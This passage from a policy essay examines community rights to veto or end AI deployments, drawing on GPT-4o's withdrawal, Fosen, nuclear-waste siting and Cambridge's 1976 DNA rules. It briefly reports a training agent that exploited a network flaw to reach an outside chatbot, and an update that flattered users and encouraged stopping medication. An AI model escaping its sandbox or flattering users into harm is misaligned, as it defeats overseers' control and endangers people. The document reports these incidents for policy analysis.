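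| Broken systems | Third parties whose software or routines depend on the model | None | Repairs to systems they may not have known were at risk |
| Benefits forgone | The community, including members who wanted the model | Everything the model would have done for them | Whatever it would have done from then on |

The developer's sunk investment is the weakest reason to let a deployment continue, because the money is gone whatever the community decides. But a company that has spent heavily will lobby and sue to protect its future sales. Frontier developers pay for training before anyone outside can judge the finished model, so even a veto before release comes after much of the spending. A veto over worldwide release could waste most of that money, while a county's refusal wastes little of it if the company can sell the model elsewhere.

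A refusal can hold even after a lot of money has been spent, if nobody relies on the service yet. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against using nuclear power. The country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was already complete. Its owners never started it, so no household lost electricity it had been using.

The effects on third parties are the hardest to foresee. Many companies build products that send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it kept the model in the API. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that four days later OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so companies that had tuned their products to later behaviour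 had to adapt them. Those companies' customers may never have known which model they were using.

### What a developer can undo

The table ranks four kinds of deployment from the most to the least reversible.

| Deployment | What the developer can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | All access | Users' habits, and the results of advice they have followed |
| Hosted model built into a hospital or public office | All access | Staff cuts, new procedures and software that expects the model's answers |
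| Agents with standing access to accounts | The agents' next actions | Payments and messages already sent, and permissions that nobody has revoked |
| Open weights | Its own hosting and future versions | Every copy that others have made |

This ranking does not match the harm that stopping would cause. Switching off a hospital's model could endanger patients, while switching off agents that book restaurant tables would do little harm. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also be worse than letting it finish, for example if it has cancelled someone's insurance but not yet bought the new policy.

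The technical step of ending a deployment can be very fast. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Each job needs permission to call the model, and the system refuses permission once someone has marked the job as stopped. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). Control Room covers research rather than customer services, which OpenAI can take offline by separate means.

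People can take hours to stop an AI system after software detects a problem. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and someone began checking three minutes later. Stopping the job then took two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. No customer relied on that job, and OpenAI needed no one else's agreement to end it. A county ending a deployment would have to gather evidence, hear from the hospital, hold a vote and then find another way to answer the phones.

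A community can do the least to end a deployment when the model's weights are open. Publishing weights resembles releasing a self-propagating gene drive. A hosted model is closer to an island release of immune mice that carry no drive, which Buchthal and colleagues expect people could reverse by trapping the mice and bringing back wild ones.

Published model weights differ from a gene drive in several ways. People have to choose to copy weights, while a drive spreads whenever the animals carrying it breed. Running a frontier model also takes expensive hardware. A government could forbid hospitals and banks from using a published model and expect most of them to obey. Models also go out of date, whereas a drive might persist as long as the species does.

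In other respects, open weights are harder to control than a gene drive. Copies can reach every continent in a day, while a gene drive needs many generations to spread. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A termination right could therefore end the open and lawful uses of a published model but would do little to stop criminal use, which may be why the community objected.

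### What happened when people lost a model

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users losing a model they relied on. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (Techzine), or within days, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026).

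Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. Wu later collected 61,846 posts covering eight months, which shows that the protest lasted but not how many people shared its aims.

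On 29 January 2026, OpenAI tried a second time to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, giving about two weeks' notice. Users objected again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time the company went ahead. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had more of the warmth and creative ability people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the attachment, since users on the free plan could not choose the model. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT every week, 0.1% could also mean several hundred thousand people.

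An earlier episode suggests that recent changes are easier to reverse. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week after complaints began (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). Few people had built their work around a week-old version, and the previous one was ready to replace it.

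A community that wants to end a deployment to protect its members faces a difficulty if some of them are attached to the system. OpenAI has described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduces unhealthy emotional reliance. If a patients' association wanted to withdraw a chatbot to prevent such reliance, the people it most wanted to protect might suffer most from losing it.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) measured how Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 affected software developers' work. It compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using records of 88,022 people on the code-sharing site GitHub from eight weeks before the suspension until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%.

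*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied the same suspension over a shorter period, comparing the four working days before it with the four after, and found a different result. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, while less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had reported a fall of around 50% over those two days in how often people published finished software. That is a narrower measure of output, and the sample was smaller.

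Bonabi and colleagues argue, plausibly, that four days is too short to capture work that unfolds over weeks. Neither study is much evidence of the losses a suspension would cause today. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, other AI coding tools remained available, and some Italians may have got round the block with virtual private networks.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days. The ten people whose diaries they analysed put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in others. One would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Some also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. The researchers had chosen people who depended on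 these tools, so the results do not describe workers in general. They also cite a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers used AI at work, but many could probably have managed without it.

Except in the Korean experiment, people who lost one model could turn to another. A termination right that covered every model used for a given purpose, rather than one company's product, would remove those substitutes and make ending a deployment harder on users.

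None of this evidence concerns a hospital or public office that has reorganised itself around a model for several years. An older kind of infrastructure is a better guide to such cases.

### The Fosen wind farms

In 2010 Norway's energy regulator licensed wind farms on the Fosen peninsula, where Sámi herders keep reindeer in winter. The herders appealed, but the energy ministry upheld the licences in 2013. Construction began in 2016, while the legal dispute continued. In December 2018 a United Nations committee asked Norway to suspend work at the Storheia site, and the government declined. By 2020 Storheia and a second site, Roan, had 151 turbines between them.

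On 11 October 2021 Norway's Supreme Court unanimously held that the licences for both sites were invalid because the turbines violated the herders' right to enjoy their own culture under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The court rejected a lower court's view that money for feeding fenced-in reindeer during winter would prevent a violation. But the case had reached the Supreme Court as a dispute over compensation, and the judges did not order anyone to remove the turbines.

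The turbines were still running in February 2023, 500 days after the judgment, when Sámi activists began a protest at the energy ministry. The government apologised the following week and acknowledged a continuing human rights violation. The southern group of herders settled that December, and the northern group settled in March 2024. Under the southern settlement, the wind farm's owner pays about 7 million kroner a year (roughly $700,000), the state has to find more winter grazing, and the herders can veto an extension when the licence expires in 2045.

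The herders had won in court, but in practice their right to keep the turbines off their pastures had become a right to compensation. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule had become a liability rule. The owners could physically have dismantled the turbines, but they had spent a great deal on them, customers were using the electricity, and the largest owner at Storheia was a state company. The government therefore had its own reasons to leave the turbines standing when it decided whether to enforce the judgment.

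Fosen is only one case, and the herders may have preferred a settlement to more years in court. Still, it suggests that the date of a ruling can matter as much as its content, since stopping in 2016 would have cost the owners much less. A law that let a hospital install a model while the county's challenge was pending would give the vendor a similar reason to prolong the case, so a right to terminate needs to include a power to suspend the installation until a court decides.

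### When a termination right stops being credible

A termination right gives a community influence only if the vendor believes the community would use it. A simple model shows how that belief can fade. Suppose the hospital's AI system does *h* dollars more harm each month than the arrangement that would replace it, and would otherwise run for *T* months. Ending it in month *t* avoids harm worth *h*(*T* − *t*) but has a one-off cost, which starts at *E* and grows by *g* each month as the hospital dismisses staff and connects more software to the system.

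Termination is worthwhile as long as

*h*(*T* − *t*) > *E* + *gt*,

so the right stops being credible at

*t*\* = (*hT* − *E*) / (*h* + *g*).

Suppose the harm is $1 million a month, the planned life is 36 months, and the exit cost starts at $3 million and grows by $2 million a month. Then *t*\* is 33/3, or 11 months. At that point the county would spend $25 million to avoid $25 million of harm. If auditors need a year of patient records to show that the system makes more errors for local people, then by the time the county learns it has a reason to use the right, ending the deployment would cost more than the harm it would avoid.

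| Change to the example | Month when the right stops being credible |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| The harm is ten times as large | About 30 |
| The county pays only a third of the exit cost | 21 |
| A fallback halves the monthly growth in exit cost | 16.5 |
| A bond pays $9 million of the exit cost | 14 |
| Both the fallback and the bond | 21 |

If a harm is severe, a community's right to end a deployment stays credible for most of the system's life. The right is therefore weakest against moderate, persistent harms, which regulators may also be most likely to overlook.

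In the row where the county pays a third of the cost, it would be willing to terminate until month 21, but after month 11 it would save less than everyone together would lose. If the vendor bears the other two-thirds, the county's right to terminate may simply give the vendor a good reason to fix the errors. But if that share falls on patients in the next county who use the same system, they have a strong claim to be heard before the county terminates.

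In the model, exit cost rises in a straight line, but GPT-4o's history shows that it can also fall. In August 2025, OpenAI could not remove GPT-4o without a user revolt. Six months later, most people had moved to its successors, and OpenAI removed it without reversing the decision. A community that cannot practically end a deployment today might be able to do so once a good replacement exists, provided its right to end it has not expired.

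### Staged release

Several remedies are meant to give the community evidence before a deployment becomes harder to end. One is to release a system in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. It could not recall a version after publishing it, but it could still have withheld the larger ones. Buchthal and colleagues plan something similar for their mice, starting on mostly uninhabited islands.

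Small trials can miss rare errors. Suppose a model fails to recognise one emergency in every 10,000 calls, and a pilot clinic takes 5,000 calls in six months. The clinic has a 61% chance of seeing no such failure. The county would then approve a wider release without having seen the problem, so it would need to keep its right to terminate through the later stages.

### Expiry unless renewed

A licence that expires unless the community renews it, like the Navajo board's research permits, puts the burden of acting on the vendor. Federal licences for American hydroelectric dams work the same way and usually last 30 to 50 years. In 1997 the federal energy regulator refused to renew the licence of the Edwards Dam in Augusta, Maine, and ordered its removal so that fish could swim upriver to spawn. The dam was 160 years old and still producing electricity. A demolition crew breached it in 1999.

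The Edwards Dam was an easy case in one respect, because its capacity was only 3.5 megawatts and few people would miss its power. Regulators have renewed the licences of many larger dams. An expiry date does not reduce the exit cost by itself, because a hospital that assumes the county will always renew may still dismiss its nurses. The length of the term also matters. In the worked example, a one-year licence would expire a month too late, while the herders at Fosen have to wait until 2045.

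AI companies would have a weak case for calling short terms unworkable, since they impose them on their own customers. OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, about four months after their launch. A hospital that can cope with its vendor replacing the model several times a year is already partly prepared for a county's refusal, though going without any model would be harder.

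### Continuity plans

A continuity plan sets out how a service would continue after a termination. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a more limited form of continuity, in which business and education customers can keep using some older models for a transition period. This helps when a company replaces one model with another, but not when a community objects to both models.

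Under a serious plan, the hospital would keep enough trained nurses to answer the phones and have them work without the model one day a month. The Korean diaries give some support for such drills, since people recovered a clearer sense of their own work within four days. The county would also learn from the drills how long a real withdrawal would take. They would be expensive, because the hospital would be paying for skills it bought the model to replace. If paying for a safe fallback wipes out the savings, the model was a worse bargain than it looked.

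### Bonds paid in advance

Even a good plan fails if nobody has the money to carry it out. Mining law requires companies to provide money or a guarantee before they dig. Under a 1977 American law, for example, a coal company must post a bond large enough for the government to restore the land if the company does not. An AI vendor could similarly post a bond to pay for temporary staff, software repairs and the transfer of records.

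Mining and drilling also show that bonds can be inadequate. Some American states accepted a coal company's own promise to pay instead of a guarantee from a bank or insurer. When three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding. For oil and gas wells on federal land, the minimum bond stayed at $10,000 per lease from 1960 until 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that bonds in 2018 averaged about $2,100 per well, while restoring a site cost between $20,000 and $145,000.

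Estimates can also be far too low even when everyone is acting in good faith. At the Ranger uranium mine in Australia, which Parliament had exempted from the traditional owners' veto, the operator expected restoration to cost A$973 million. In 2022 it raised the estimate to between A$1.6 billion and A$2.2 billion. A bond for an AI system would have to be recalculated every year, because the hospital would grow more dependent on the system after the vendor had paid.

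The bond should cover only documented costs and go to whoever bears them, including the patients' clinic in the next county. If the money went to the county's general budget, councillors could end a useful system to fill a deficit. Small vendors might struggle to afford a bond, which would favour the largest AI companies, although an insurer could provide the guarantee for a fee. For models with open weights, a bond could compensate some victims, but it could not pay for a withdrawal.

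## Designs for a binding right, tested on three deployments

Expiry dates and bonds help only a community that already has a right to refuse an AI system. That right could be a local veto over one use, a national or regional veto over access to a market, a suspensive veto that delays a release until the developer meets stated conditions, or a citizens' assembly whose refusal binds a licensing authority. The table gives a version of each that is specific enough to test, with illustrative deadlines and thresholds.

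| | Local veto | Market-access veto | Suspensive veto | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The elected council of the place that would use the system | A national regulator, or a regional one such as the European Commission | A public review board with a majority of lay members | 100 adults chosen by lot |
| Trigger | Notice that a public service plans to let AI influence decisions about people | A developer's application to offer or publish a frontier model | Notice of a new model or a major change to one, before staff start using it | An application to the licensing authority |
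| Procedure | An independent test on local cases, a hearing and a vote | An assessment, with a reasoned answer to objections from affected groups | The board sets conditions and an outside tester checks them | Evidence from both sides, then a secret ballot; refusal takes 60 votes |
| Deadline | 90 days | 120 days | 180 days | 12 weeks |
| Override | The national government, if the service would fail and no alternative exists | The legislature, by passing a law | A court, if a condition has nothing to do with a stated risk | Two-thirds of the legislature, within 30 days |
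| Enforcement | The contract is void and the city cannot pay the vendor | Fines; orders to app stores and cloud companies | Daily fines; a court order against release | No licence; release without one is an offence |

In all four designs, the deadline starts to run only when the developer has supplied the required information, so a developer that held back test results would delay its own release. If the holder then misses the deadline, the deployment goes ahead.

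Three deployments will test the designs. A city wants an AI system to rank applications for emergency housing. A company wants to offer a new frontier model over the internet to customers worldwide. Another company wants to publish the weights of a model that is nearly as capable.

### Local vetoes and nuclear waste

The longest record of local vetoes over a risky technology comes from the search for places to bury spent nuclear fuel. Burial benefits the whole country but leaves one town living above the waste.

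In Sweden, protests forced the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, to stop test drilling in 1985. In 1992 SKB wrote to every municipality asking for volunteers. Two agreed to feasibility studies, but voters in both then rejected any further work, according to PNNL's *Sweden*. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) describes how SKB turned to places that already had nuclear facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tierp rejects waste site* reports that the council of Tierp still refused a site investigation, by 25 votes to 23. Oskarshamn and Östhammar accepted.

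Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to seven, with three abstentions (Dalton, 2020, *Municipality Approves Repository Plans, Paving Way For Gov’t Go-Ahead*). The government approved it in January 2022, almost 11 years after SKB applied (Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, *The licensing process*).

Finland also gives the host municipality a veto. The government cannot endorse a nuclear facility unless the municipality supports it, according to the regulator's guide *Before construction of nuclear facility*. Eurajoki agreed to host Finland's repository, which passed its safety review in 2026 and is the first in the world to reach the operating licence stage (Nuclear Engineering International, *Posiva repository clears safety review*).

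Sweden's new law on nuclear facilities, *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), lets the government approve a waste site over a municipality's refusal only if the site is exceptionally important to the nation and no better site exists. The government cannot use this override if a suitable site is available in another municipality that would probably accept it. The law provides no override for a new reactor. A municipality's approval lasts five years.

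In the United States, a 1982 law let a state's governor veto a nuclear waste site and let Congress override the veto by a simple majority in each chamber. Nevada's governor vetoed the site at Yucca Mountain in April 2002, after the federal government had spent 12 years and $6.8 billion studying it, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bush Approves Yucca Nuclear Waste Site* (2002). The House of Representatives overrode the veto by 306 votes to 117 a month later, and the Senate by 60 to 39 in July (LCV's *Yucca Mountain*). ILSR, a research group that favours local control, had predicted that Nevada would struggle to sustain its veto. Nevada had no reactors, while the 31 states that did held 62 of the Senate's 100 votes.

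So the states that wanted to get rid of their waste could outvote the one that would receive it. A good override has to prevent the people who benefit from a project from outvoting those who bear its risks. Sweden does this by requiring the government to look for a willing host before it overrides a refusal. A similar test for the city's housing system would be whether another product, or more staff, could do the job.

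Overriding Nevada did not get the repository built either. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008 but tried to withdraw it in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project. One reason was that Harry Reid, a Nevada senator, had become majority leader. These are only three countries, and the Nordic hosts already had nuclear plants. Still, the Nordic countries found a solution even though their hosts could veto it, and the United States, with a weaker veto, did not.

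The comparison supports a local veto over a local use much better than it supports a veto over a worldwide release. Sweden needed only one willing municipality, so each refusal just moved the search elsewhere. If Sweden had needed every municipality to agree, Tierp's two-vote majority would have ended the project.

Critics also argue that organised interests can capture a local veto. MKG, a Swedish environmental group, reports in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that Östhammar relied heavily on nuclear jobs, that SKB supported local sport and culture, and that the municipality had an agreement for compensation if the government approved the repository. But Kari and colleagues found that Östhammar challenged SKB's plans and sometimes changed them, while Eurajoki mostly trusted the safety regulator and focused on the economic benefits.

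Capture is a good reason to doubt that an approval reflects what residents want, but a weaker reason to abolish the veto, because a company that needs no approval doesn't have to win anyone over. Capture can also produce refusals, for example if a vendor that lost the housing contract pays for a campaign against the winner. Requiring the council to disclose such payments and base any refusal on a published test would make this harder, though a company could still secretly pay through a local group.

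### A veto over market access

Under European Union rules adopted in 2015, a member state can ban farmers from growing a genetically modified crop even after the EU has approved it. The state can cite reasons such as farming policy or land use, without disputing the safety assessment. Seventeen countries, along with parts of Belgium and the United Kingdom, opted out within months.

A similar rule for AI would let a country keep a frontier model off its market without proving it dangerous. But countries that banned the cultivation of genetically modified crops still imported genetically modified animal feed. A country that refused a model would likewise still import goods and software that foreign companies had made with it, and its own companies would have to compete with those imports.

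One objection is that elected governments already hold this power. They largely do, since a parliament can ban a product at any time and the European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models. But most governments have no duty to decide before a model is released, and a regulator that acts later has to take the model away from people who use it.

The design in the table adds that duty and requires the regulator to give a reasoned public answer when affected groups oppose a model. A translators' union or a patients' association, for example, could challenge the answer in court but could not block the model. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call this a community veto, but not a reason to reject the licensing requirement.

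Bargaining power also depends on market size. A company would probably change a model to keep its European customers, but it might withdraw from a small country that set unusual conditions. Kenya would have more bargaining power if it decided jointly with its neighbours, but they might then outvote it.

### Delay until conditions are met: Cambridge, 1976–77

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for this work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It was to operate at P3, the second-highest of four physical containment levels. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper and called public hearings.

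On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account from the time, it covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. Scheffler, however, describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended the moratorium by three months (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*).

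The city also set up a review board, to which the city manager appointed residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had not chosen scientists because the dispute had begun among them and it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones without a fixed opinion. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory designs and reports from their safety committees. It met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*.

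In February 1977 the council turned the board's advice into law by nine votes to none. Vellucci had wanted a ban but voted for it too, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) allowed most of the research on several conditions:

- Laboratories had to follow the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), train their staff and monitor whether the modified organisms survived in workers' bodies.
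- Each university's safety committee needed a member from the community whom the city had approved.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories.
- The most hazardous experiments remained forbidden.

A violation could cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

Cambridge is good evidence against the objection that ordinary people lack the expertise to decide. The board could start from the NIH guidelines and ask what they left out, instead of inventing a safety standard. A board on frontier AI would have less to build on, since many of the rules come from the developers. It would need its own technical staff. It would also need a legal right to the developer's records, since an AI company might not cooperate as the universities in Cambridge did.

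The objection about speed is harder to answer. The city took seven months to go from moratorium to ordinance, and some of the work moved elsewhere. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid the delay he expected from the city's rules. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models about four months after launch, so a seven-month review could end after the model had already been retired.

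But Cambridge took seven months to write rules for a whole class of experiments, and afterwards the committee only had to check whether each proposal complied. An AI board could set its conditions once and check each new model against them in weeks. It would need more time only when a model could do something the board had not anticipated, which may happen fairly often with frontier models.

Cambridge's rules did not drive the biotechnology industry away. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge partly because neighbouring cities had no settled policy. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville, which had no rules, after residents objected and the city considered a ban. It moved to Cambridge in 1982. Scheffler concludes that companies came to value predictable rules. But they also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules may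 have mattered less than the location.

Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted annual permit reviews, because it feared losing its permission after spending millions on the site. AI developers would probably object to expiring licences for the same reason.

Cambridge's system also decayed quickly. The city accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and by 1979 the oversight committee had too few members to function. Biogen's application prompted the city to revive both. A suspensive veto needs a permanent budget and staff, or a developer may find nobody to notify. It is unclear how much harm the delay prevented, since recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than many people had feared.

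### Assemblies chosen by lot

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected residents study a question, hear from experts and reach a decision. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026), in *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, recommend assemblies for disputes over data centres. Drawing on an assembly about data use in New York, they argue that ordinary people can handle complex technical questions given time and support. Both work for organisations that promote such methods. The assemblies they propose would make recommendations rather than binding decisions.

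Governments have sometimes promised more, while AI companies have offered much less.

| Exercise | Participants | What they could decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, voting system (2004) | 160 residents | The proposal that would go to a referendum | 57.7% of voters said yes, short of the required 60% |
| South Australia, importing nuclear waste (2016) | More than 300 residents | Nothing; their advice went to the government | Two-thirds rejected the plan, and the government dropped it the next year |
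| South Korea, two unfinished nuclear reactors (2017) | 471 citizens | Whether to finish them; the government promised to comply | 59.5% chose to finish them, and work resumed |
| France, climate policy (2019–20) | 150 residents | Proposals that the president promised to pass on "without filter" | He rejected three, and the government weakened or dropped others |
| Anthropic, principles for a chatbot (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an experimental model | Anthropic later adopted one of them for Claude |
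| Meta, behaviour of chatbots (2023) | About 1,500 people in four countries | Nothing; Meta wanted to learn their views | Researchers published the results |
| OpenAI, behaviour of its models (2025) | About 1,000 people | Nothing; OpenAI compared their views with its rules | OpenAI changed some of the rules |

The companies consulted people about how a chatbot should behave, but not about whether to release it. These consultations may have improved the products, but participants could not delay a model or see confidential safety tests, and each company decided which suggestions to accept.

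South Korea came closest to a binding assembly. President Moon Jae-in had promised as a candidate to cancel the reactors, but his government paused construction for about three months while the citizens studied the question, then accepted their decision to continue. However, its commitment to accept the result was political rather than legal, and a state company had already spent more than a billion dollars on the project. A refusal might have been harder to enforce. South Australia's assembly did refuse, but its government was free to ignore the decision. The nearest legal model for a binding refusal is the criminal jury, since a judge generally cannot overturn an acquittal.

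An assembly chosen by lot is harder to capture than a town council, because a company does not know in advance whom to lobby. It is also somewhat protected against disinformation. Voters in a referendum may see only the richer side's advertisements, whereas assembly members hear and can question both sides. In a survey at the start of the Korean process, more than a third of people had no opinion, and members had a month to form one. They could still read false claims at home, and whoever chooses the witnesses has great influence. If each side picks half the witnesses, disinformation is a weaker objection to an assembly than to a referendum.

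A small sample can also misrepresent the public. Suppose that half of all adults would refuse a model after hearing the evidence. A random assembly of 100 would reach the 60 votes needed to refuse it only about 3% of the time. The assembly would refuse it about half the time if 60% of adults would, and about 99% of the time if 70% would. These figures assume that everyone invited takes part, but people with free time and strong interests are more likely to accept.

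Members of an assembly do not answer to voters, which is a serious objection to giving them the last word. The override in the table lets a large majority of elected legislators reverse a refusal if they act openly and soon.

### The city's housing system

| Design | City housing system | Hosted frontier model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local veto | Stops it | Stops use by the city's own services | Stops use by the city's own services |
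| Market-access veto | Stops it, along with the same product in other cities | Stops lawful access in one country or region | Stops publication only if the developer is under the regulator's authority |
| Suspensive veto | Delays it until the errors are fixed | Delays it wherever the board has authority | Delays publication if the developer is under the board's authority |
| Citizens' assembly | Stops it, at a high cost for one product | Stops it where the licensing authority has power | Stops publication if the developer needs that authority's licence |

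The local veto fits the housing system best. The council can decide within 90 days, and a delay leaves the existing staff in charge. The council needs to know how the system would have ranked past applications, how often it would have been wrong, and for whom. An average score is not enough because, as *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out, an AI system can satisfy most people while consistently failing a minority. The council can test the system on past applications without the model's weights or the company's trade secrets.

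A vendor that ignores the refusal does not get paid. Residents can ask a court to enforce the refusal if the mayor ignores it, which would close the loophole that Denver's mayor used to keep the Flock cameras running. This case best supports the claim that elected governments have this power, because a council can already refuse to buy software. The design adds notice, an independent test and a rule that binds the mayor.

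However, the people most at risk are those who need emergency housing, a small minority of voters, so a council might accept a cheap system that treated them badly. Applicants should therefore be able to demand a test, or a suspension if serious errors appear later. Dai and colleagues propose collecting people's reports about an AI system and acting when a pattern emerges. One rejected family cannot tell whether the system makes mistakes about families like theirs, but 40 similar reports might justify an investigation. Reports alone should not trigger a shutdown, because an organised group could submit false ones.

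A suspensive veto would work nearly as well if the errors can be fixed. A market-access veto is too broad, since it would also remove the product from cities where it works. An assembly would cost too much for one piece of software, but it could sensibly decide once whether the city should use AI at all to rank people in need.

### A hosted model released worldwide

A local veto would do little here, but a national regulator could do more. The regulator would need the results of tests for dangerous abilities, evidence that the safeguards work, and a record of what went wrong while the company used the model internally. If the company released the model anyway, the regulator could fine it and order app stores and cloud providers to stop offering the model. These measures would work against a company with offices and customers in the country, but poorly against one with neither.

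A suspensive veto suits this case better than a permanent refusal. If a company finished a new model every four months and each review took six months, the reviews would overlap, and the board would usually have one or two models under review at once. Releases would still come every four months, each six months later than otherwise. The delay would give banks time to repair their software but make patients wait longer for any medical benefits.

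The main weakness is jurisdiction, because only a government with authority over the developer could delay the release everywhere. For many leading models, that government is California or the United States. Cambridge could act alone because Massachusetts cities had broad powers over public health, and the state's highest court later upheld a similar use of those powers. California's frontier AI law would stop San Francisco from acting alone in the same way.

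A citizens' assembly faces the same limit. If 100 Americans chosen by lot refused a model, their refusal would also bind a Kenyan hospital that wanted to use the model. An assembly drawn from the whole world would be fairer, but it would have no licensing authority to bind. An American assembly would be easier to defend if it could only delay the release, or if other countries could ask for access on their own terms.

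None of this would stop the developer's own staff from using the model unless the rule covered internal use. The suspensive design does cover it, because it requires notice before staff start using a model. Some testing would have to be exempt so that the board had results to judge. The developer could be tempted to call ordinary work "testing", so outside inspectors would have to check how many staff used the model and for what.

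### Publishing the weights

Because nobody can recall published weights, a refusal has to come before publication, from an authority that can give orders to the developer.

For this case the default in the table should be reversed, so that publication cannot go ahead if the holder misses the deadline. A mistaken publication is permanent, whereas a mistaken delay sets back users' access by some months, and the developer can still offer the model as a hosted service. The override should also be slower, because a legislature that reversed a refusal could not undo the publication afterwards.

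The holder would also need different information. Tests of the model's normal safeguards are little help in judging a version whose weights anyone can retrain, so the tester should remove the safeguards before measuring what the model can do.

A suspensive veto and an assembly both fit this decision fairly well. Twelve weeks is a short time to wait before doing something nobody can undo, and an assembly can weigh the value of open research against the danger of misuse, which is not a purely technical question. The assembly's refusal might still achieve only a delay if a foreign rival is close behind.

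If a company published the weights without permission, courts could fine it and prosecute its managers, but the copies would remain. The threat of punishment should deter a large company with assets to lose. It would do much less to deter an employee who leaked the weights anonymously, so the authority would also have to require strong security before the model was finished.
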